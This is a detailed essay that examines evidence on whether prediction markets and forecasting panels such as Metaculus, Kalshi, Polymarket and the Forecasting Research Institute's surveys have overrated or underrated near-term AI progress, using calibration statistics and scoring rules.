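An invented example shows how the average return on the same purchases depends on weighting. An exchange has one event with eight company contracts and two events with a single contract each. Cheap purchases lose 30% in each of the eight company contracts and gain 40% in each of the two single ones. The average return is −16% if contracts count equally and +17% if events count equally. If traders put 90% of their money into the eight-company event, the pooled return is −23%.

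The real data show the same pattern. Across Polymarket, cheap purchases lost 6.3% when each contract counted equally and gained 4.1% when each event counted equally. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe traced almost the entire reversal to the number of contracts in each event. In events with more than 25 contracts, cheap purchases lost 34% when each contract counted equally. But returns didn't fall steadily as the number of contracts rose. Cheap purchases made large gains in events with two to five contracts and a small loss in events with only one.

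This problem could affect Tech. Its 4,308 traded contracts, including some that hadn't resolved, belong to only 1,016 events. At least half of those events have a single contract, so the others, about 500 at most, hold more than three-quarters of Tech contracts. Counting events equally could shrink Tech's loss or even turn it into a gain, as it did for the exchange as a whole.

Counting contracts and counting events are both valid methods. Counting contracts suits a reader who looks up the price of one company's contract and wants to know how such contracts usually turn out. A test of whether traders overrate technology should lean towards counting events, because eight contracts on one month's ranking all depend on the same result. If Google leads, all the other contracts lose, so the eight together test traders' judgement only once.

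The results also depend on the period studied. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe kept only contracts due to close at least 90 days before the end of their data, cheap purchases across the exchange gained 30.7% with contracts counted equally but still lost 24.4% with the money pooled. The 6.3% loss for the typical contract therefore depends on contracts due to close after late December 2025. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe call the losses on early 2026 purchases provisional, because the data include only contracts that resolved quickly. If the same is true of Tech, a loss that looks like a lasting feature of technology contracts could reflect a few months of trading.

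### What the Tech result says about AI

The 20.7% loss on cheap Tech purchases is weak evidence that capability contracts are overpriced, because those purchases include No as well as Yes. If Yes on a model release costs 94 cents, No at 6 cents is a longshot. If such No purchases lose money overall, the releases were more likely than their prices implied, and Yes was underpriced. The loss is consistent with traders overrating unlikely breakthroughs, but also with traders underrating likely product launches.

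The Tech category also covers much more than AI. Asterisk's writer counted $25 million in AI contracts, about a tenth of what traders spent on Tech contracts on Polymarket alone. The two totals differ in date and method, but they suggest that the accuracy of AI contracts could be quite different from that of other Tech contracts without changing the category's average much.

An analysis of AI contracts alone would have a small sample, which would make bias hard to establish. For example, *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a paper mainly about automated machine learning, includes a check of 178 resolved Polymarket contracts. Among the 160 contracts priced at up to 55 cents, prices implied 60 wins, but there were 50. The shortfall is in the direction of the usual longshot bias, but the paper concludes that the sample is too small to establish it.

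### A preference for "yes"

The favourite–longshot bias applies equally to Yes and No bets, but capability contracts could also be overpriced because people prefer to bet that something will happen. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O’Hara, 2026) found such a preference on Kalshi. Using data from July 2021 to March 2026, it compared 15,516 "single-name" contracts, each about one company or person, with 462,651 "broad-based" contracts on topics such as share indices, inflation and the price of Bitcoin.

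In the single-name contracts, 60.9% of what takers bought was Yes, but 32.5% of the outcomes were Yes, both weighted by trading volume. This difference doesn't prove that Yes was overpriced, because a contract that wins 32.5% of the time is fairly priced at 32.5 cents. The average Yes price in these contracts was 38 cents.

Bartlett and O'Hara therefore compared prices with outcomes directly. They averaged the Yes price over the first 80% of each contract's trading life, to exclude the final stretch when the result is becoming obvious, and weighted each contract equally. Across 6,386 single-name contracts, the price was 4.5 percentage points too high on average. Contracts priced in the forties resolved Yes 37% of the time. For broad-based contracts, the average gap was only 0.2 points.

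These figures come from the July 2026 version of the paper. In an earlier version, the gap in the middle of the price range was in the same direction but more than twice as large. In May, Edelstein (2026) reported in *Better To Bet on ‘No’ In Order To Win Money At Kalshi* that contracts priced at about 46% had resolved Yes only 21% of the time.

The single-name contracts in Bartlett and O'Hara's data were overpriced at every price level. For a contract at 10 cents, the favourite–longshot bias and the preference for Yes both predict that Yes will win less often than its price implies. For a contract at 70 cents, the longshot bias predicts that Yes will win more than 70% of the time, while the preference for Yes predicts that it will win less. The preference for Yes was the stronger of the two in these data.

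Many AI contracts resemble the single-name group because they ask whether a named company will release a model, make an announcement or top a ranking. If they share that group's bias, Yes would be overpriced by a few points at every price level, as the first half of the claim under test predicts. But the resemblance is only partial. Most single-name contracts concern topics such as Spotify and Netflix rankings, or which words someone will say in a speech or on an earnings call. Only 41 of the 15,516 are labeled "OpenAI governance", the only label that names an AI company, and those concern how the company is run, not what its systems can do.

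The preference has persisted as Kalshi has grown. Makers would have won about 54% of single-name contracts if takers' choices had been unrelated to the results, but they won 63%. The monthly gap between the actual and expected rates grew from almost nothing in 2024 to between 10 and 18 percentage points by early 2026. Bürgi and colleagues found that the longshot bias weakened somewhat in the first months of 2025, so the two biases may be moving in different directions.

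A trader could try to profit by selling Yes on every single-name contract. Bartlett and O'Hara calculate that makers who did only this would have earned $9.9 million, compared with $4.6 million for makers who took both sides. But their results would have varied more than three times as much from contract to contract, and all of the contracts in the worst fifth resolved Yes. Sellers risk trading with a buyer who already knows the answer. On a contract about an AI company's next announcement, that buyer might be one of its employees, which gives outsiders a reason not to sell even when the price is too high.

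The same calibration test gave smaller gaps in most other categories on Kalshi. Yes contracts were overpriced by 3.1 points in entertainment, 1.3 in sports and 1.1 in politics (standard error 0.6). Politics is the closest of these to AI regulation, and the estimate there is evidence against the idea that governance contracts are underpriced. Le's average political intercept is close to zero, so it doesn't support that idea either. But both figures combine elections with government decisions, and traders may be much better at judging a candidate's chances than at judging when a legislature will act.

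## How did Metaculus do on the AI questions that have resolved?

Metaculus labels its questions by subject, so anyone can score the AI ones separately. Four analyses did so between July 2021 and July 2023, whereas none of the large studies of exchange trades scored AI questions separately. Every question in the four analyses had resolved by mid-2023, and nobody has published a comparable study since. The analyses reached different conclusions about whether forecasters expected too much of AI, partly because they scored different kinds of question.

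### Forecasters expected 17 events and got 11

Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, wrote the July 2021 analysis. Forecasts usually move towards 0% or 100% as the outcome becomes obvious, so he used each forecast as it stood a quarter of the way through the question's duration. Of his 64 resolved questions, 41 were about whether an AI development would happen by a given date. All had horizons under a year, with a median of 77 days, so they test fairly directly whether people overrate near-term capabilities.

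The crowd's probabilities added up to about 17.5 expected events, but only 11 happened. The average forecast was about 43%, and about 27% of the questions resolved Yes, a gap of 16 percentage points. If the crowd had been perfectly calibrated and the questions independent, there would have been a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer events. Dillon still considered the evidence weak, because a slow few months for AI could push many of the questions towards No together, making a low total more likely than the calculation implies.

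The Brier score didn't reveal the gap. It was 0.2027, and a perfectly calibrated crowd making the same forecasts would have expected 0.2032. Overestimating unlikely events doesn't necessarily make the score worse than the forecasts imply. If a forecaster says 40% and the true chance is 40%, her expected penalty is 0.24. If the true chance is only 30%, her expected penalty falls to 0.22, because the event is more predictable than she thinks. She would have done better still by saying 30%, but the score alone doesn't show that.

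Another 16 questions had numerical answers, such as how many machines would pass a speed test. The results were evenly split between those suggesting faster or riskier progress than the crowd expected and those suggesting slower or safer progress, so there was no sign of optimism. But the crowd was overconfident. It gave each result a 50% chance of falling within a certain range, so about eight should have fallen outside, but 14 did.

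The last seven questions asked for a date, and six of the events came earlier than the crowd's median. Questions about early events resolve first, so Dillon also looked at the date questions that were still open. In all, the crowd had given 11 events at least a 25% chance of happening by then. Its forecasts implied that about six or more would have happened, and four had. That agrees with the result for the 41 yes-or-no questions, although one of the events counted as not having happened may have happened without anyone resolving the question.

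Some questions resolved No for reasons largely unrelated to AI's capabilities. In one case, nobody seems to have tried to beat the record. In another, researchers met the technical requirement but didn't submit the work to a journal, which the question also required.

### Was the crowd close to chance?

A second analysis, in March 2023, looked at accuracy instead of direction. It cited a Brier score of 0.237 for the community forecast on AI questions, against 0.126 across all subjects, and described the AI forecasts as close to random because a constant 50% forecast scores 0.25. About 36.5% of the yes-or-no AI questions it examined had resolved Yes. Someone who knew that share in advance and forecast it on every question would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the crowd.

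Metaculus replied that the 0.237 figure came from a small subset of its AI questions. It gathered every resolved question from four AI categories, which gave 64 yes-or-no questions with 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 users. The community forecast scored 0.207 on these. A second Metaculus forecast, which gives more weight to users with good records and pushes the combined figure away from 50%, scored 0.182.

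Both scores beat a constant forecast of 50%, but that is easy to do when most questions resolve No. Metaculus reported in a later comparison of people and forecasting bots that about 70% of the questions on its main feed resolve No. On such a mix, forecasting 30% every time, which takes no knowledge of AI beyond that base rate, scores 0.21. If the 64 AI questions split the same way, the community forecast did only slightly better than that, and the weighted forecast did clearly better.

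Metaculus used a simulation to argue that its score of 0.207 was compatible with good calibration. It treated the average community forecast on each question as the true chance of Yes, repeatedly drew random outcomes for all 64 questions, and scored the forecasts against them. Nearly a quarter of the simulated scores were worse than 0.207 even though the forecasts in the simulation were perfectly calibrated, so the real score doesn't prove bad calibration.

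The result doesn't prove good calibration either, as Metaculus acknowledged. The simulation could miss the error most relevant here, which is probabilities that are too high on average. Dillon's 41 events produced almost exactly the Brier score a calibrated crowd would expect, even though the crowd's probabilities were 16 points too high on average. A more useful check would compare the number of Yes outcomes among the 64 questions with the sum of the forecast probabilities. Like Dillon's calculation, the simulation assumes that the questions are independent, so it understates how much the score can vary by chance.

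### AI compared with other subjects

AI questions might score badly because they run for longer. A reader of the March 2023 analysis asked about this, and its author replied by comparing forecasts made the same length of time before resolution. The table gives the Brier scores.

| Time before resolution | All subjects, community | AI, community | AI, weighted | Number of AI questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
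| At resolution | 0.092 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 46 |
| 1 month | 0.112 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 40 |
| 6 months | 0.127 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 21 |
| 1 year | 0.145 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 13 |

The community's scores on AI were roughly twice as bad as its scores on all subjects at every horizon, so horizon doesn't explain the difference. Metaculus suspects that AI questions may be harder. But six months before resolution, the weighted forecast on AI was nearly as accurate as the weighted forecast on all subjects, which scored 0.109, so some users evidently knew more than the median reflected. The weighted forecast's advantage over the median was smaller across the larger set of 64 questions, and the one-year figures are based on only 13 questions.

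Sarma and colleagues write in their review for RAND that forecasting platforms show strong calibration on short-term, well-specified questions, and they doubt only whether this carries over to general AI. The Metaculus record on AI questions supports the claim of strong calibration less than their review suggests. Dillon's questions were short-term and mostly specific, yet the forecasts on them were probably too high.

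### Scoring forecasts of a number

Metaculus also scored 88 AI questions whose answers were numbers or dates. Users answer these with a probability distribution, so the Brier score doesn't apply directly. Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which turns one numerical question into many yes-or-no questions. For every possible threshold x, the distribution implies a probability F(x) that the answer will be x or lower. The CRPS is the average Brier score of all those implied forecasts:

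CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[outcome ≤ x])² dx

The integral is over the question's allowed range, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The bracketed term is 1 if the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a question allows answers from 0 to 100, a forecaster is certain that the answer is 60, and it turns out to be 80. She is completely wrong for every threshold between 60 and 80, a fifth of the range, and completely right elsewhere, so her CRPS is 0.20. If she had spread her probability evenly from 0 to 100, she would have done slightly better, with a score of 0.17.

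On the 88 numeric questions, the community forecast scored 0.096 and the weighted forecast 0.103, where lower is better. A forecast that spread probability evenly over the allowed range would have scored 0.172. Metaculus resampled the questions to see how much luck could have affected the result, and found a less than 0.1% chance of a score as bad as the even spread's. It concluded that its forecasters had done considerably better on numeric questions than on yes-or-no questions.

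That comparison is doubtful because the CRPS depends on how wide a range the question's author allowed. For example, if a benchmark's record is 90 out of 100, it can't fall, so a forecaster who knows nothing else could spread her probability evenly between 90 and 100. If the result is 95, her CRPS is under 0.01 (lower is better), while an even spread from 0 to 100 gets 0.29. Her large advantage comes from ruling out results below 90, which everyone already knew were impossible.

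The weighted forecast did slightly worse than the community's on these numerical questions, though it had done better on the yes-or-no questions. In the comments, Metaculus explained that the community had been overconfident on its worst numerical AI questions. Pushing an overconfident forecast further towards the extremes makes it worse. Dillon had found the same overconfidence in his 16 numerical questions.

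### The AI Progress tournament

A CRPS measures how far off a forecast was, but not whether it was too high or too low. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, tested the direction of the errors using a tournament with prize money that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. All 69 had numeric answers, and he used the weighted forecast when each question closed, typically between four months and two years before the answer was known.

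For each question, Prieto calculated the outcome's position, meaning the percentage of the forecast distribution that lay below the true value. One question asked for the best score in January 2022 on COCO, a test of finding objects in images. The median forecast was 58.9, with a 25% chance of a score above 62.1. The best score was 63.3, which had a position of 93%. On tests where lower scores are better, Prieto reversed the scale so that a high position always meant faster progress than forecast.

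If forecasts are well calibrated, these positions should be spread evenly, with a tenth below 10% and half below 50%. If forecasters expect too much progress, the positions bunch at the low end. Prieto checked for an even spread with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest difference between the actual and expected shares of positions below any level. The largest difference was about 13 percentage points. With 69 questions, it would have had to be about 16 to be statistically significant, so the test found no statistically significant bias across the whole tournament.

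The result changed when he divided the questions into four categories. The table shows the average position in each, calculated from the tournament's data on individual questions. An average of 50% means no bias in either direction.

| Category | Questions | Average position | 95% interval | Forecasts of progress were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 32 | 63% | 52% to 74% | Too low |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 37% | 21% to 54% | Perhaps too high |
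| Computing power | 10 | 24% | 8% to 40% | Too high |
| Publication counts | 17 | 23% | 13% to 32% | Too high |

About half of the benchmark results fell in the top quarter of the forecast distribution. This is evidence against the claim that people overrate near-term capabilities, but it is weaker than it appears from the table. The 32 questions cover only 13 benchmarks, most of them at two or three dates, and a forecaster who underestimates a benchmark result for June will probably underestimate the result for the following January too. If each benchmark counts once, the average position is still 62%, but the interval widens to 45–78%, which includes 50%.

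The forecasts were also too narrow. For the COCO record in June 2021, the forecast put half its probability between 57.3 and 57.6, close to the existing record. A paper published about a month after the question closed raised the record to 58.7. A record can only rise, so when a forecast is concentrated on no change, any surprise will look like an underestimate of AI. Forecasters could make this mistake without having a low opinion of the technology, by assuming that a quiet few months would continue. They sometimes overestimated progress too. They expected the best score on WikiSQL, a test of translating questions into database queries, to reach 91.6 by February 2023, but it stayed at 87.8.

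The errors on computing power and publications were larger, but they had less to do with AI itself. The forecast for graphics performance per dollar in January 2022 was almost three times the actual figure. Prieto attributed this to a temporary rise in chip prices, caused by supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Several other computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Forecasters also expected the number of AI papers to keep growing exponentially. They predicted about 9,600 new preprints on language processing in the year to January 2022, but there were about 8,100. A forecaster could overestimate the number of papers and still be right about what the systems described in them could do.

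None of the four categories covers regulation, so the tournament can't test whether forecasters expect too little of governments.

The results for Dillon's events and the tournament's benchmarks could both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. A forecaster can underestimate how much a record will rise over the next year and still put too high a probability on a dramatic result by December, especially if she starts from 50% on any yes-or-no question and adjusts too little. Many of Dillon's events also required somebody to enter a contest, publish a paper or meet an unusual condition. And he used the community forecast from early in the period a question was open, when forecasters had had less time to respond to news, whereas Prieto used the weighted forecast at the close.

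### Objections to the tournament study

Prieto also concluded that the forecasts only narrowly beat chance. He used a logarithmic score, which compares the probability density a forecast put on the true value with the density an even spread would have put there. Each additional point means that ratio doubles. The average score was 0.70, so a typical forecast put about 1.6 times as much density on the true value as an even spread. The average for all numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17, or about 4.5 times as much. About 70% of the tournament's forecasts beat the even spread.

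Peter Mühlbacher, a research scientist at Metaculus, objected in the comments on Prieto's post that the 70% figure sounds worse than it is. For example, a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice gives 7 the highest probability and 2 and 12 the lowest. An even spread over the eleven possible sums gives 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12 more probability than the perfect forecast does, and one of those sums comes up a third of the time. The perfect forecast therefore beats the even spread on only two rolls out of three.

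He also objected to using forecasts at closing time to compare the tournament with the rest of the site. Many tournament questions closed over a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus, so their final forecasts were made further in advance. He suggested averaging each forecast's score over the whole time its question was open, though he expected the AI questions to still score worse. Prieto accepted that this was an important caveat if most other questions closed much nearer to resolution. Within the tournament, questions with longer horizons had not scored worse.

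Mühlbacher mainly wanted to know whether the bias on benchmarks was a lasting tendency or an accident of this set of questions. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress up to then. He didn't conclude that it would continue to do so, because he had learned from the experience and other forecasters probably had too. In August 2023 Metaculus opened a question on where benchmark results would fall in its future forecast distributions, and Mühlbacher warned that forecasters might overreact to the study. No published analysis reports the answer to that question.

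An earlier Metaculus series shows no sign of bias in either direction. In late 2019 and early 2020, a mix of leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety specialists answered questions on a separate part of the site, and 34 of the questions had resolved when Prieto scored them. On the 11 numerical questions, the average logarithmic score was 1.77, far better than in the tournament. On the 23 yes-or-no questions, his estimate corresponds to a recalibration slope of about 2, which would mean that the forecasts were too close to 50%, but the interval runs from about 1, which would mean they needed no correction, to about 7.

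### Since 2023

No published study has tested for bias in Metaculus or Manifold forecasts on AI questions that resolved after mid-2023. The closest attempts either combine AI with other subjects or have serious flaws. Epoch AI checked later benchmark forecasts, but those forecasts came from a survey.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that the Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.084 on 568 yes-or-no questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. The study examined whether language models and people make the same forecasting errors. It grouped AI with the rest of technology, and only 60 of the 259 questions in its comparison of subjects had resolved after ChatGPT's launch.

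*Calibration City*, a project by the independent developer wasabipesto, matched 931 markets across Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus to score the platforms on equivalent questions. Metaculus did best on science, but the published results don't include a score for AI, although one of the project's funders had asked for one. Metaculus has recently published plenty of research on AI, but the 11 analyses in *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) mostly examine how well AI systems forecast rather than how well people forecast AI.

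The largest collection of AI questions comes from Manifold. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a blog post whose author used an AI model to gather the data, covers 4,215 resolved markets labelled "AI". It compares market prices with a baseline that gives every market on a topic the same probability, the share of that topic's markets that resolved Yes. For AI, prices were about 17% better than the baseline three days after a market opened, 31% better halfway through and 64% better three days before resolution. The figures were 17%, 29% and 52% for sport, and 25%, 38% and 67% for American politics. AI was therefore a fairly typical subject on Manifold, although Metaculus had done notably badly on it.

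Across all subjects on Manifold, the probability of Yes was about 8 percentage points too high three days after a market opened and 6 points too high halfway through its run. The post doesn't give these figures for AI markets alone. Part of the gap may come from more than 6,000 markets on people's New Year's resolutions for 2024, only 16% of which resolved Yes.

Readers also pointed out that the author had selected markets using information that was unavailable when traders set the prices. The sample left out every market that lasted less than a week, so a market due to run for a year was excluded if the event happened on the third day. Leaving out such markets makes the rest look overpriced. Using only resolved markets can have the opposite effect, since events that happen early are the first to resolve. The author tried to correct the selection, found it harder than expected and said the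 post would go back to draft.

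## When forecasters put numbers on AI progress, were they too high or too low?

Research panels supply some of the evidence that Metaculus lacks after mid-2023. Most of the panels' forecasts of AI capabilities were too low. The size of the error depended heavily on who was on the panel, and sometimes on the question's wording.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest about threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Most of its 172 questions are about future years, but 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

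The table shows the probabilities that participants gave to four AI results, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
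| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Assigning a low probability to something that then happens doesn't by itself prove the forecast was wrong, but all four results were better than participants expected. General improvements in language models helped with all four, so they are weaker evidence than four independent surprises would be.

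The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. So general pessimism about technology can't explain the low AI forecasts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

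Across all 38 questions, individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. AI test scores changed quickly, so the result doesn't show that extending the trend would have predicted them.

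### The forecasts that Steinhardt commissioned

Some participants in the tournament knew that an earlier group had badly underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Its forecasters predicted that the record on one of them, MATH, would be 12.7% in June 2022. The record was actually 50.3%, and a single model, Minerva, had raised it from 7%. One tournament participant cited this error as a warning not to underestimate future progress.

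In the tournament's first stage, superforecasters gave a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024. They had not foreseen Minerva, which appeared close to the deadline for those forecasts, and they later raised their forecasts. By June 2023 the record was 69.6%.

Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, compared several groups' forecasts for June 2023. His own forecasts, from July 2022, were close, with the MATH result at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Metaculus made similar forecasts and did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was far outside the range they had thought plausible. Their median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing methods would give 74.2%.

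After the same well-publicised miss, some forecasters corrected their error and others repeated it. A Hypermind participant suggested that the site's traders were less well informed, and that displaying the current score next to the question drew their forecasts towards that score. Luck could also explain much of the ranking, which is based on two benchmarks and one year of results.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

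Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered an AI Digest survey on what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. The table gives the starting values, median forecasts and outcomes that Epoch AI published. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which substantially raised the starting scores on two of the benchmarks.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | The forecast was |
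|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% | Too high |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
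| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |

Respondents' written explanations suggest why two of the benchmark forecasts missed. On Cybench, many respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Others described the exercises as hard without looking at how fast scores had been rising. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents argued that companies were training their models specifically for the test, and that once scores start to rise, they usually climb quickly to the maximum. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and is puzzled that the score stopped at 81%.

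The accurate overall median on FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks because it combined answers that were too low with answers that were too high. People who answered before o3 were around 30% below the final result, and those who answered afterwards were around 10% above it. The RE-Bench result is uncertain because it comes from a single model on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other models released late in the year might have scored higher.

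Part of the revenue error came from the survey itself. Its starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the companies' total revenue was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, and it grew about 4.8 times. With the right starting figure, the forecast growth gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains less than half of the gap. On public concern, Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a round number such as 1% or 2%.

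AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise the official risk ratings of its own models. These were yes-or-no questions with a deadline, like most exchange contracts. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, and dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before the year ended. This suggests underpricing rather than overpricing, but three questions are weak evidence. If the probabilities were right and the events independent, all three would happen about 12% of the time. OpenAI also decides its own ratings, so respondents had to predict the company's willingness to announce a risk as well as the models' abilities.

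Respondents could add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, averaging 81%. For revenue, only 58% did. The benchmark figure contrasts with the overconfidence Dillon found in numerical forecasts on Metaculus. But only a minority of respondents gave a range, and all the ranges for a question were tested against the same outcome.

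### What the respondents had in common

AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and they had unusual views. Half expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and 90% by 2040. The median forecast in Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers was 2047. Three-quarters of AI Digest's respondents gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less.

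Only one of this group's five benchmark forecasts was clearly too high, and two were clearly too low, which is not what we would expect if enthusiasm for AI leads people to overrate near-term capabilities. A more sceptical group would probably have given lower numbers and made larger errors on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, though it might have done better on SWE-bench Verified.

The survey may also have selected for knowledge. People who subscribe to a newsletter about AI forecasts follow the test scores closely, and may forecast them well regardless of when they expect human-level machines. The survey results fit this explanation. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher forecasts on FrontierMath, but across the five benchmarks they were about as accurate as those who gave later dates. The group with later dates was slightly more accurate, but the difference was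 not statistically significant.

Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027* and helped create the survey, ranked 10th, 16th and 41st of the 413 people on the leaderboard. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they did particularly well on Cybench and public concern. They did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they overestimated progress. The survey's next edition closed on 25 January 2026 and asks about benchmark scores, revenues and public opinion at the end of 2026, so nobody can score it in full yet.

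### The expert panel that began in 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose membership is very different. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions, and LEAP sends out a new survey roughly every month. Most of the questions concern 2030 or 2040, but events have already overtaken several of the forecasts.

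| Question | Asked | Median expert | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | 2025 | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming | Late 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
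| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting | Early 2026 | 2030 | Roughly level by July 2026 |

The largest miss was on FrontierMath. When Murphy and colleagues asked in 2025, 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the score passed 90% about four years early.

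The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the experts' 2030 forecast for the programming test came true within weeks. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%. The error is partly due to the test's small size. A reader pointed out that the relevant set had only 15 problems. At the time of the survey, the four best models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. The new model solved five, so the record rose fivefold although only two more problems had been solved. The question also asks for the best result on any set of problems, so one unusually easy set is enough to raise the score.

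Superforecasters expected AI to win on ForecastBench by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems have probably matched superforecasters. Parity falls short of a win, so the question remains open, but even the 2028 forecast now looks late.

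Todd, who sits on the panel, found the same pattern in other forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. He found that only AI company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, with what they promised within six months typically taking six to eighteen months. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have had little effect on economic output and employment by now. Todd had argued in 2025 that general AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he chose which forecasts to review after the results were known, so his list is not a representative sample.

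One of his examples is weaker than it looks. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. But LEAP had told respondents that the starting level was 2%, so they expected the share to double. The researchers who produced the 2% estimate later revised it to a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. If 5.7% is comparable with that midpoint, the share grew by only about 40%, and the panel overestimated how fast adoption would grow.

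### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, which tests AI models, measures how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that a model can do. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts the model has an 80% chance of success. When LEAP opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. Experts expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

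The experts' median almost exactly matches METR's older trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months. At that rate, 1.5 hours in late April becomes 3.4 hours by the end of December. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, which would give 7.5 hours. It also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, so relying on the older trend was not unreasonable. Todd says his own forecasts were too low because he often went halfway between the slow trend and the fast one, and progress stayed on the fast one.

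METR's published measurements may not show how far off the panel was. As of August 2026, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed no new measurement after 8 May, and several notable models had no result. If METR adds nothing before the end of the year, a forecast of 3.4 hours will count as slightly too high, even though Todd thinks the true figure is on course for about 6. The measurements are also imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 at a 50% success rate was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

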